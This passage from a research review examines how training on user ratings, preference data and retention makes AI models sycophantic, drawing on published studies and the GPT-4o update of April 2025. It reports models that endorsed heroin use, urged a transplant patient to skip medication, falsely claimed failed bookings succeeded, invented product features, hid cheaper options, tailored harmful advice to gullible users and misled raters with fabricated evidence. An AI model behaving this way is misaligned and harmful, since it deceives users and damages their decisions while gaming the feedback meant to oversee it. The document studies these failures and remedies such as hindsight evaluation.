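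They also wrote answers to 266 common misconceptions. The preference model chose a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception over a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that explained the mistake over the agreeing answer, but it chose the agreeing answer 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Crowd workers also tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access, but they did not hold the misconceptions, which should have made them better judges than users who did. This evidence suggests that a warning to the bookkeeper needs to include reasons if it is to be preferred over encouragement. Even then it may not be, because nobody can look up whether her plan is a mistake.

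In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) re-examined the preference data in light of the objection that agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong, so raters who prefer an answer that confirms a true claim are judging well. The researchers had a model rate each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and label the user's claim with categories such as valid, invalid, contested or unverifiable. On 299 test cases, the model matched the majority of human judges 92% of the time on whether the agreement was inappropriate.

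The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, raters preferred the more agreeable answer to the less agreeable one. The raters were crowd workers acting as users in HH-RLHF (the dataset from the 2023 study), Chatbot Arena users voting on answers to their own questions, and annotators from five countries in Community Alignment.

| Type of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
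|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |

This confirms the direction of the earlier finding but weakens the simplest explanation, that raters reward agreement whatever the user says. The overall preference for agreement is small, ties are the most common result in every dataset, and much of the preference is for agreeing with claims that deserve it. In Community Alignment, raters were slightly more likely to prefer the less agreeable answer when the user's moral claim was invalid.

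A small preference can still matter if training magnifies it. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%. When the two answers differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable one was therefore preferred about 59% of the time, the same preference implied by the live chat by Cheng and colleagues. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also warn that a dataset full of valid claims may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model that agreement is rewarded in general. They did not train any models on these datasets to test this.

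The largest figure in the table, +23.4, is for Chatbot Arena users with an invalid view of a moral or personal matter. This fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that people favour agreement more when they judge answers to their own prompts. However, the two answers in Chatbot Arena usually come from different models, so differences other than agreement could also explain the figure. The effect of high stakes was also inconsistent. The overall preference for agreement rose from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes claims in Chatbot Arena, but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

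### Raters who became easier to convince

Approval and quality can separate because people prefer agreement, but also because training can make wrong answers harder to spot, as Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used questions about long passages of text and programming problems, both with known answers. For the questions, they trained a small Llama model on a reward learned from Chatbot Arena votes and, in a second version, on a reward learned from people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, a solution earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people check programs with a few simple tests.

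They then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students to judge answers from before and after training. The readers had three minutes for each answer and the students had ten, and both earned more for correct judgements. With the Chatbot Arena reward, approval of the answers rose by 9.4 percentage points while the share of correct answers barely changed. Readers approved 46.7% of the wrong answers written before training and 70.2% of those written afterwards. On programming, approval rose by 14.3 points, and the students' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The trained models had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones.

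These results may not be reliable, though they would otherwise be strong evidence for the claim about approval, because the raters were real people trying to be accurate. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected the problems in one of the experiments, reran it, and found no support for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people. Until someone corrects and repeats the other experiments, it is safer not to rely on the figures above.

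### When a model does the rating

Developers increasingly use a language model as a judge to score answers against written criteria. Unlike a user, the judge has no stake in the user's plan, but its criteria can still make it prefer agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 desirable values, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. They asked Claude Opus to write scoring criteria for each, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for supportiveness penalised answers that "challenge the user's position", and those for social harmony called for avoiding contentious corrections even when the user had the facts wrong.

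The researchers then trained a small Llama model using each set of criteria, and using an opposite set that played down the same value. After 1,000 training steps, the models wrongly agreed with users in 39.9% of test cases when the criteria stressed the value and 36.9% when they played it down. The rate was 37.9% for models trained with a judge that used neutral criteria. Stressing the value led to more wrongful agreement than playing it down for all 20 values, and the gap grew throughout training, from 0.3 points at step 10 to 3.0 at step 1,000.

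The effect is small, and the researchers had looked for values that would produce it. With 20 values chosen at random, the direction of the difference varied. Still, a company could easily make supportiveness a scoring rule for its assistant and reward agreement without meaning to.

### Simulated users with thumbs

A thumbs-up comes from the person the advice is about, and an assistant with memory may know a lot about that person. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) studied what a model learns from this kind of rating. The experiments used simulated users because repeatedly deploying harmful models to real people would have been costly and possibly unethical.

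The researchers started with a Llama model that already had safety training and trained it further in rounds. In each round, the model talked to users played by another language model, which also rated its answers. The researchers then updated the model on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations and used the updated model in the next round. The update method, KTO, learns from single answers marked good or bad rather than from comparisons between answers, so it suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

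Two of the four settings involved personal decisions. In one, users badly wanted to do something harmful and approved of answers that supported them. In the other, users were unsure whether to do something harmful. The third setting was booking a trip or a table, where the booking system always failed, and the fourth was political conversation.

Within a few rounds, the model was giving advice that its original version almost never gave. It told a chef in recovery that taking a small dose of heroin before a critic's visit was a great idea. It told a transplant patient that missing a dose of anti-rejection medicine probably wouldn't make much difference. When the booking system failed, the model often told users that their booking had gone through.

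The researchers had designed the simulated users to reward such answers, so the model predictably learned to give them. The experiment doesn't show how many real users would press thumbs-up for encouragement to take heroin, but it is more informative about how training behaves if a few would. In one version, 2% of the users rewarded harmful support and the rest rewarded good advice. The model could see notes on each user's history and character, and it learned to give harmful support to the 2% and sensible advice to nearly everyone else. For a man who had shouted at his wife and staff, it suggested exploring the causes of his anger if the notes described him as independent, but blamed his family and staff and told him to assert his dominance if they described him as gullible.

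This kind of targeting would be hard to detect with the randomised trials described in the last section. If harmful advice turned a good result into a bad one for every user in that 2%, the share of people with good results would fall by only 2 percentage points, while average thumbs ratings would go up. A trial would need about 9,800 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that fall, and in practice far more, because some of the 2% would ignore the advice or would have done badly anyway.

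Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will score it. Deployed assistants do know things about their users, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that this affects their answers. They gave 14 models a short profile of the simulated user just before a question designed to invite agreement. Every model wrongly agreed more often, by 7 percentage points on average, ranging from 0.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect. The results show that current assistants can adjust how much they agree depending on who they are talking to, but not that training on user ratings taught them to, since the study did not test why the models respond to profiles.

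As a first remedy, Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the conversations they trained on, but it improved the models' scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the problem was shrinking. Even without the safety examples, the harmful models often scored no worse on these tests than the original model.

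The researchers then had GPT-4o Mini read the conversations and remove the harmful ones before training. This often helped, but not reliably. In the booking setting, the model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and started talking users out of booking. When one user wondered whether subtitles at a film festival would be tiring, the model agreed that they could be and suggested watching a trailer first. Cautious advice that happens to suit the assistant is harder for a judge to recognise as harmful than a lie about a booking, because it looks much like ordinary good sense.

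The setting with undecided users is especially relevant to hindsight ratings because users acted on the advice and then kept talking. The transplant patient skipped the medicine, then came back and reported feeling free and liberated. Her ratings after the decision still rewarded the advice, because she had felt the relief but not yet any harm to her organ. The researchers wrote the simulation this way, but in many real decisions relief also comes before any harm, as in the bookkeeper's first weeks after she resigns.

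### Advice about products, meals and courses

Liang and colleagues tested their formal account of foresight and hindsight value by training models to give advice in three settings: an online shop, a restaurant guide and a course catalogue. Every conversation involved three options, each with a price and eight features. The customer had one firm requirement, such as an 8K screen, and had to ask the assistant which options met it. The assistant could see the full listings, but these sometimes marked a feature as "not specified".

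The researchers scored each decision with a measure they call true utility:

- A customer who buys nothing scores 0.
- A customer who buys something that lacks the required feature scores −1.
- A customer who buys something suitable scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best choice scores 1.

A larger Llama model played the customers. It compared two conversations about the same kind of purchase and chose the one with the more satisfactory service. For each setting, the researchers collected 10,000 of these comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation, and held back 1,200 test cases. In ordinary training, the simulated customer chose right after the conversation, before learning anything about the product.

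As this training went on, satisfaction rose and true utility fell in all three settings. The assistant learned to fill gaps in its knowledge with whatever the customer wanted to hear. In one case, a customer needed an 8K television and preferred a cheap one. Two sets, priced at $1,860 and $1,438, had 8K screens. The listing for a third, priced at $1,010, did not specify its resolution. The assistant said the $1,010 set had an 8K screen, and the customer bought it.

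By the end of training in the shop, one version of the assistant had an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average true utility of −0.71. Since no purchase can have a true utility below −1, at least 71% of its customers had bought something that lacked the feature they needed. On average, its customers would have done better buying nothing.

### How simulated hindsight works

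The remedy that Liang and colleagues propose leaves most of the training unchanged and moves the moment of rating. For each comparison, it works as follows:

1. The assistant has a conversation with a simulated customer about the three options.
2. The customer decides which option to buy, or to buy nothing.
3. A separate model, the outcome model, works out what happens next. In the shop, this means finding out whether the product has the required feature.
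4. The evaluator sees the conversation and the outcome and then says which of two such services was better.
5. The developer trains the assistant on these judgements in the usual way.

The assistant can still persuade a customer to buy the wrong television, but doing so no longer earns a reward, because the evaluator learns about the screen before choosing. In partial hindsight, the evaluator gets limited information about the outcome, as a real buyer would, while in oracle hindsight it gets full information.

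The table gives results for the shop with a small Llama model as the assistant. PPO and DPO are both standard training methods. PPO trains the assistant against a reward model, using new answers the assistant generates during training, while DPO trains it directly on a fixed set of comparisons.

| Training | When the evaluator judged | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
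| PPO | Straight after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | +0.18 |
| PPO | After an outcome simulated by the assistant's own small model | 0.49 | +0.12 |
| DPO | Straight after the conversation | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.35 | +0.18 |

Training on immediate ratings did more harm with PPO than with DPO, as one would expect if stronger optimisation exploits a faulty signal more. The third row shows that the method can help even when the outcome model isn't very good, at least when that model's task is as simple as checking a feature.

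Simulated hindsight did not make the assistant fully candid. In one case, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, which two machines had, one at $950 and one at $770. The assistant, trained with partial hindsight, recommended the $950 machine and said it was the only one that met the requirement. The customer bought it and got the right racks, so the outcome looked good even though a suitable machine cost $180 less. Liang and colleagues present this as a failure of partial hindsight. An evaluator who sees only how the chosen option turned out, and not the counterfactual outcome, cannot penalise an assistant for hiding a better option.

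### Two hundred shoppers

Simulated customers might be easier to fool than people, so Liang and colleagues also recruited 200 people online. Each person did one of ten shopping tasks with a chatbot. Half used a model trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained on partial hindsight. They asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, and the researchers counted returns as regret.

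| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | +0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People's immediate ratings of the two assistants differed by only 0.05 points, about a third of the standard error, although one assistant left people worse off than buying nothing and the other left them clearly better off. The immediate ratings therefore did not reflect the difference in outcomes, but the study also detected no preference for the harmful assistant. With about 100 people per group, the 95% interval for the difference in ratings runs from about −0.23 to +0.33. Cheng and colleagues found a preference of about a third of a standard deviation in their live chat, which is at the upper edge of that range, so this study can't quite rule out a preference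 for the harmful assistant of that size.

A company could not have used immediate ratings to tell which of these two assistants was better. Training on immediate ratings produced the worse assistant, yet real people rated it no higher than the other one. The simulated customers who supplied the training data may have been easier to please than real people, or a model trained on hindsight may learn to be pleasant as well as accurate. The paper's design can't separate these explanations.

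The researchers checked their simulated customers against people. In ten scenarios, with 30 people in each, the simulated customer always preferred the same shop as most of the participants, and its purchases matched theirs 95% of the time. Ten matches out of ten is encouraging but limited evidence, because if the true rate of agreement were 75%, that result would still happen about one time in 18.

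People rated the hindsight-trained assistant higher when they had done better, even before they knew the result (p = 0.0005). Ratings of the assistant trained on immediate ratings had no significant relationship with how well people had done (p = 0.47). A plausible explanation is that an honest assistant sounds less pleasing when no product fits, while an assistant trained on approval sounds pleasing whether or not one does. If so, immediate ratings contain useful information until a company trains on them. A company might find that its thumbs ratings correlate well with results, then lose that correlation by training on the ratings.

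The second round of ratings is also evidence about whether people blame their advisers. After learning the result, people who had used the assistant trained on immediate ratings lowered their ratings of it by more than a full point on average, which put the better assistant well ahead. Shoppers in this position have little else to blame, because the assistant told them the product had a feature that it lacked.

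### From a television to a career

Liang and colleagues score a purchase by whether the product has the feature the user wanted. To score a bookkeeper's decision to open a catering business the same way, a developer would first have to define a good result, which could be income, free time, pride in the business, or some mixture that she might describe differently in two years. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that decisions with several stages and interacting causes will need more elaborate simulations, and that people value the same outcome differently.

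The outcome model would also have a much harder job with the bookkeeper. In the shop it only had to check whether a product met a requirement, but here it would have to estimate local demand, her costs, her stamina and the chance of a rival opening nearby. An assistant cannot gain by making these estimates worse, but both models may have learned the same mistakes. If the assistant overrates small businesses because its training data are full of success stories, an outcome model built from the same data may overrate them too, and the simulated futures will make the bad advice look sound. A developer could reduce this risk by fitting the outcome model to records of how earlier users' plans turned out, but that brings back the problem of collecting those records.

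Chance adds a difficulty that doesn't arise in the shop, where a television's screen is the same from one purchase to the next. Suppose a plan has a 60% chance of gaining the user 10 points and a 40% chance of losing her 50, for an average loss of 14. If the evaluator sees one simulated future per comparison and prefers whichever advice turned out better, the endorsement will beat the warning 60% of the time. Because the comparison records only which answer won, not by how much, training would favour endorsing a plan that loses points on average, even though the simulated futures were drawn from accurate odds. Showing the evaluator a hundred futures at once would fix this, much as Hogarth and Soyer helped people judge odds by letting them watch many outcomes.

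The shoppers also learned their results in the same session, which took about five minutes. Their purchases were imaginary, and they were paid $1.10. None of them had months to grow attached to the product, blame a bad winter or forget what the assistant had said. Their second ratings show how people judge advice when someone tells them plainly and promptly that it was wrong. The studies of regret and self-serving attribution suggest that people who find this out slowly, through their own experience, may judge the advice differently.

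The study also did not capture the value of a good warning, because people who decided not to buy received no further information before their second rating. A developer using a simulation can fill this gap by having the outcome model run both the plan the user dropped and the one she followed. Simulated hindsight could therefore, in principle, provide information that even years of follow-up could not.

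Training may not need to simulate careers if honesty learned in one setting carries over to others. Liang and colleagues trained an assistant only on shopping, then gave it standard tests of truthfulness on other subjects. On one measure of hallucination (inventing false information), the original model was right 44% of the time, the version trained on immediate ratings 43%, and the version trained on hindsight ratings 50%. The differences were smaller on a test of how far answers shift to suit the user's stated preferences, where the models scored 0.685, 0.700 and 0.667 respectively and lower is better. Williams and colleagues found that harmful behavior learned in some settings also spread to others.

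A developer could therefore train an assistant on decisions whose results are easy to check and hope that it becomes more candid about other decisions. The gains so far are modest and come from factual questions. To test the idea on advice, researchers could train an assistant on purchase decisions and then measure how often it endorses plans that experienced advisers consider unsound, such as leaving a salaried job with eight months of savings and no customers.

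## Records from deployed assistants: thumbs, A/B tests and return visits

In April 2025, OpenAI added users' thumbs ratings to the rewards it used to train GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Researchers had tried similar training on simulated users, but ChatGPT had about 500 million real users a week. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what went wrong, and journalists later interviewed its employees. These records, together with Anthropic's study of rated Claude conversations, show what satisfaction signals pick up in practice, but none tracks the outcomes of users' decisions.

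### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The April update combined several changes, including better memory of past conversations, fresher data and new ways of using feedback, such as a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had found each change beneficial when tested separately, but believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

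An invented example shows how adding one signal can weaken another. Suppose the primary signal scores an agreeable answer 1 point below a balanced one, while the thumbs signal scores it 2 points above. If thumbs make up 10% of the total reward, the agreeable answer scores 0.7 points lower overall. If they make up 40%, it scores 0.2 points higher, and training favours it. The two answers score equally when thumbs make up a third of the total. OpenAI's accounts don't include the real weights.

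Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter about how companies train language models, offers an outsider's explanation of why the thumbs signal had so much influence. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) points out that preference models usually learn from pairs of answers, whereas a thumbs rating concerns a single answer. He infers that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict the ratings and that GPT-4o easily learned to exploit it. He also doubts that the two buttons are equally informative. People press thumbs-down in frustration, but he has long wondered who regularly presses thumbs-up.

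User approval had already shaped GPT-4o before April. ChatGPT often shows users two answers and asks which they prefer, and OpenAI trained updates to the model on millions of these choices, according to *Inside OpenAI’s decision to kill the AI model*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Mint. Extracts from another Journal article, *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, report that prerelease versions trained heavily on such signals improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. Engineers kept relying on the signals because users liked the results, although some staff had warned against overusing them.

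OpenAI had several kinds of evidence about the April update before releasing it. The row on return visits comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

| Evidence before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
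| A/B test, ratings and preferences | Users liked the new version |
| A/B test, return visits | Users were more likely to come back daily |
| Expert testers | Some felt that the model was slightly off |
| Evaluation of sycophancy | None in the release process |

The sources differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and set up a discussion channel about sycophancy. In both accounts, the positive signals from users conflicted with the judgement of a few people. OpenAI released the update because of those signals, and later called that decision wrong.

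OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI reported that the withdrawn model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

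This is strong evidence that the company's satisfaction signals did not detect the fault. It is weaker evidence that the fault itself raised those signals, because users in the A/B test received all the changes at once and may have preferred the new version for its memory or its up-to-date knowledge. Lambert raises the possibility that the update was a better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. An average could hide such a failure. Suppose that 6% of conversations ask for personal guidance, as in Anthropic's sample, and that the share of thumbs-up falls by 10 points in those and rises by 2 points in the rest. The overall share would still rise by about 1.3 points.

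### What users noticed after the release

Users also helped expose the fault. As soon as the update reached everyone, people complained that ChatGPT was giving them unearned praise. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe" and was told the idea had potential. Others posted ridiculous answers they had baited the model into giving. OpenAI lists user feedback among the signals it monitored that weekend, and says real-world use helps it spot problems its own evaluations miss. So people can recognise flattery immediately, and a company that listens to them can act on it within three days.

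The A/B test missed a fault that the public noticed at once, probably because the company was adding up clicks and visits from people who each saw only their own conversations. After the release, users could compare answers, invent questions to test the model, and describe the fault in words. A few hundred angry posts can alert a company even when the same number of thumbs-down ratings would hardly change an average.

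The person who asked about the soggy cereal cafe already knew it was a bad idea, but the bookkeeper does not know that her catering business is one. An assistant can endorse her plan with a reasonable paragraph about local demand and transferable skills, and nobody would post that answer as a joke.

Less obvious sycophancy lasted much longer at OpenAI. The company went back to a version from late March, which it described as more balanced. But Altman, its chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and these included the March version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding. GPT-4o stayed the default model until August.

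One of the first warnings about the earlier versions came in March 2025, when Altman and other leaders received emails of praise from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. A measure of user satisfaction would have ranked these people among the most satisfied.

In August, OpenAI tried to replace GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating. So many users protested that OpenAI soon restored the old model for paying subscribers. Public feedback, which had helped to remove an agreeable model in April, this time helped to keep one. The users who protested may have had good reasons. Some valued the model's warmth rather than its approval of their plans, and Mint describes a man who says that GPT-4o talked him out of suicide and prompted him to repair his relationship with his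 parents. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model. People briefed on the decision said this was partly because the company found the harmful outcomes hard to contain.

Users still disagree about whether the problem has gone away. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, from September 2026, found some Reddit users saying that ChatGPT flatters less, some that it is as bad as ever, and some that the flattery is harder to detect. The reporter told ChatGPT that social media had made people happier, and it agreed only in part. In a new conversation she said that social media had made people lonelier, and the answer began "Broadly, yes". The difference might reflect the evidence about social media as much as a tendency to agree with users, and it comes from a single informal trial. But a user who made only one of the two claims would have found nothing odd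 in the reply.

### Half a million rated conversations

For Anthropic's study of Claude, Sharma and colleagues sampled over 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, spread evenly across the months. A Claude model checked each one for the potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, and for signs that this had already happened. The first section gave some of the results, and the table compares them.

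| What the classifier found | Share of thumbs-up |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential for distortion, of any of the three kinds | Above average |
| Signs that the user had adopted false beliefs | Above average |
| Signs that the user had made value judgments that were not their own | Well below average |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | Well below average |

The last row shows that a thumbs-down can register harm, and the cases behind it suggest that this happens when users learn the result quickly and have little doubt about the cause. Many users who had sent the assistant's drafts to a romantic partner or relative said they regretted it, sometimes instantly, and that the message hadn't sounded like them. Some were blocked or rejected. These users still had the conversation in front of them when they learned the result, and they knew the assistant had chosen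 the words.

The study also mentions financial losses, damaged relationships and legal trouble among users who had come to believe falsely in surveillance plots or property fraud. Yet these users thanked the assistant for opening their eyes. To someone convinced of a conspiracy, a lost friend or a lawyer's letter can look like further proof of it. A bad result therefore lowers approval only if the user recognises it as bad and traces it to the answer.

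The bookkeeper would have trouble on both counts, and she would also have to find the original conversation. A thumbs rating belongs to one answer, so if she changes her mind a year later, the company learns this only if she goes back and rates that answer. She is more likely to start a new conversation about closing a business and rate it on how kindly the assistant handles it.

Sharma and colleagues give several reasons for caution. They could see harm only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation, and people who regret following advice may never return to say so. The classifier counts regret as a sign of harm, which lowers approval in the last two rows but not in the row on false beliefs, so the high approval in that row is more informative. Users rated whole conversations, so they might have been approving of a different part of the conversation. People who give ratings are also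 unlikely to be typical of all users.

The mix of people who rate also seems to change. Over the year, a growing share of rated interactions had the potential to distort, with a sharp rise around June 2025. One explanation the researchers consider is that models got better at ordinary tasks, so fewer people gave ratings out of annoyance at plain failures, leaving other kinds of conversation as a larger share of the sample. The mix of conversations also affects the comparison with the average. Marriage advice can't produce an error message the way a broken spreadsheet formula can, so it may get fewer thumbs-downs, whatever its quality. Since the pattern held within each subject area, this is probably not the whole explanation.

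Visible harm was also very rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, the classifier found signs of adopted false beliefs in 0.048% (about 720 conversations) and of regretted or uncharacteristic actions in 0.018% (about 270). The researchers regard both figures as lower bounds. Even if all 270 of those conversations had received a thumbs-down, a company looking at the average would not have noticed.

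Thumbs ratings are only one input to training, so the researchers also tested a standard preference model on 360 artificial prompts. The first section describes the near-neutral result. They selected the prompts from a pool of 3,600, keeping those on which a Claude model instructed to behave badly most often gave a disempowering answer. For comparison, they also made two artificial scorers, one that always picked a disempowering answer where it could and one that always avoided such answers.

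Even if only 5% of answers to a prompt were disempowering, a scorer that always preferred them would select one from 32 answers about 81% of the time. The near-neutral result therefore doesn't mean that there were too few disempowering answers to select. The guidelines and other data behind the preference model may have offset users' liking for such answers, but not enough to make the model favor other answers over them.

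The researchers found flaws in the grading too. It sometimes gave different labels to two answers with no apparent difference, or to answers with identical advice because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". A company that trained its assistant on these labels might teach it to endorse the bookkeeper's plan and then remind her that the choice is hers.

### When a return visit can reflect a result

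A company can keep measuring retention for as long as it likes, which is an advantage over thumbs ratings. OpenAI has taken retention seriously for years. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023, which some colleagues found controversial. By April 2025, the rate of daily or weekly return had become an important yardstick, and it favoured the update that OpenAI soon withdrew. Cheng and colleagues similarly found that people said they would be more likely to return to an endorsing assistant.

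Lambert, by contrast, writes that the people who train models' behaviour at the leading companies do not consider retention. Both accounts could be true, since the staff who design the rewards may ignore retention while those who choose between finished versions use it. Either group's decisions can make the released assistant more agreeable.

A harmful endorsement can lower retention only under three conditions. The result has to arrive within the period that the company measures, the user has to blame the advice for it, and she has to have somewhere else to go. The share of harmed users who leave for this reason is then the product of three probabilities:

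share who leave = P(result has arrived) × P(blames the advice) × P(leaves if she does)

Suppose 20% of users who see a bad result blame the assistant, 40% of those leave, and endorsement pleases people enough to raise the share who return by 2 percentage points. The changes in retention below are for a group of users who all received a harmful endorsement, and they use invented times for when the bad results arrive.

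| Period measured | Bad result has arrived | Users lost (points) | Net change in retention (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 2% | 0.2 | +1.8 |
| One month | 10% | 0.8 | +1.2 |
| Six months | 40% | 3.2 | −1.2 |
| One year | 80% | 6.4 | −4.4 |

In this example, harmful endorsement raises retention at one week and one month, and lowers it only after about six months, when more than a quarter of users have seen the results of their decisions. The daily, weekly and monthly return rates that OpenAI watches would all rise. If half as many users had an alternative, retention would still be up 0.4 points at six months.

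A real company would also measure retention across all its users, not only the harmed ones. If 2% of users received a harmful endorsement, a drop of 4.4 points among them would lower overall retention by less than 0.1 points. With about half of users still active after a year, an A/B test would need some 5 million people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that overall drop. OpenAI has enough users, but it would have to run both versions for a year, and it released five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly the first year after launch.

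Users can meet the third condition, having somewhere else to go, by switching to another company's assistant, but they lose whatever the first one has stored about them. Harmed users may also visit more often, as the bookkeeper might if her business were failing. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 recruits for a month. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the people with the worst mental and social outcomes were, on average, those who used ChatGPT most. Lonely or troubled people may use it more, so this does not show that heavy use harmed them. But a company that treats frequent visits as a sign of success would count those people among its best results.

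Competition can also make a more careful assistant look worse on retention. In October 2025, Turley told staff that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and, according to employees who saw the message, that the new, safer ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to the goal of increasing daily users by 5%. If people can easily switch to an assistant that agrees with them, retention is a worse guide to the quality of advice.

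### Long-term satisfaction and the signals of 2026

In its first account of the April update, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to revise how it uses feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This is a reasonable response to part of the problem. If users enjoy praise at first and then tire of it, as people in the trial by Kirk and colleagues tired of a chatbot that sought a relationship, their later ratings will be more accurate.

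For advice, however, the phrase could describe very different measures. It could mean the retention just discussed, or asking people months later how much they like ChatGPT, which would mostly reflect its usefulness for everything else they do with it. It could also mean hindsight ratings of particular advice, which would come closest to the bookkeeper's result but would still omit the counterfactual outcome. OpenAI did not specify which it meant. The longer account that followed in the same week lists changes such as an evaluation for sycophancy, an optional early test phase, more weight for expert testers, and a commitment to block releases over behaviour even when A/B tests look good, but it does not return to long-term satisfaction.

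These changes may help more than the promise would have. They let expert testers, who had sensed the fault in April, stop a release. They also move part of the judgement away from users, who cannot tell at the time whether an endorsement is sound.

In August 2025, OpenAI said it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. That standard works well when someone wants a script that adds up invoices. But the bookkeeper came to decide whether to resign, and after reading the enthusiastic answer she has decided, so the conversation counts as a success whatever happens to the business. The Decoder reported that, around that time, ChatGPT would also stop giving direct advice on sensitive matters such as breakups and would ask questions to help users decide for themselves. This protects users without requiring any measure of how their decisions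 turn out, but it also means they get no warning when they need one.

The company's public statements since then suggest that it uses different signals for different purposes:

- **Flagged errors.** OpenAI tested a new default model on difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual mistakes, and said that it made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than its predecessor, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). Users had caught those errors themselves, so the test says little about errors that they accepted.
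- **Active users.** OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* reports record numbers of daily and weekly users. It also notes that people come to ChatGPT to decide what to buy, where to go and which option to choose, and presents this as an opportunity for advertising.
- **Expert criteria.** OpenAI consulted more than 80 licensed mental-health experts on a new evaluation, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report of October 2026. The evaluation covers everyday conversations about relationships and stress, and checks whether the assistant asks the right questions, recognises urgency and encourages people to seek human help.

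The expert criteria are the most promising of these for advice, because the user's pleasure in the answer doesn't affect the score. They still measure how the assistant conducts the conversation, on the assumption that good conduct leads to better decisions. OpenAI also says that, by its own measurement, GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two thirds compared with its predecessor. Independent researchers have found improvements too. One group, from City University of New York and King's College London, reported that GPT-5.2 performed much more safely than GPT-4o.

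### Detecting harmful sycophancy from the text

If ratings and return visits miss harmful endorsement, a company or an outside auditor could look for it in the answers themselves. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, tried this with 17 models. They looked for one kind of sycophancy, in which a model abandons its own view because the user has stated the opposite preference. They collected examples as follows:

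1. They wrote 600 everyday topics in 12 areas, including money, work, health and relationships. Each was a common decision with two defensible sides.
2. They asked a model 30 times whether the choice was good or bad. If at least 80% of the answers agreed, they took that as the model's own stance.
3. In new conversations, they asked the same question 30 more times, but now the user said that they preferred the opposite, without giving any reason.
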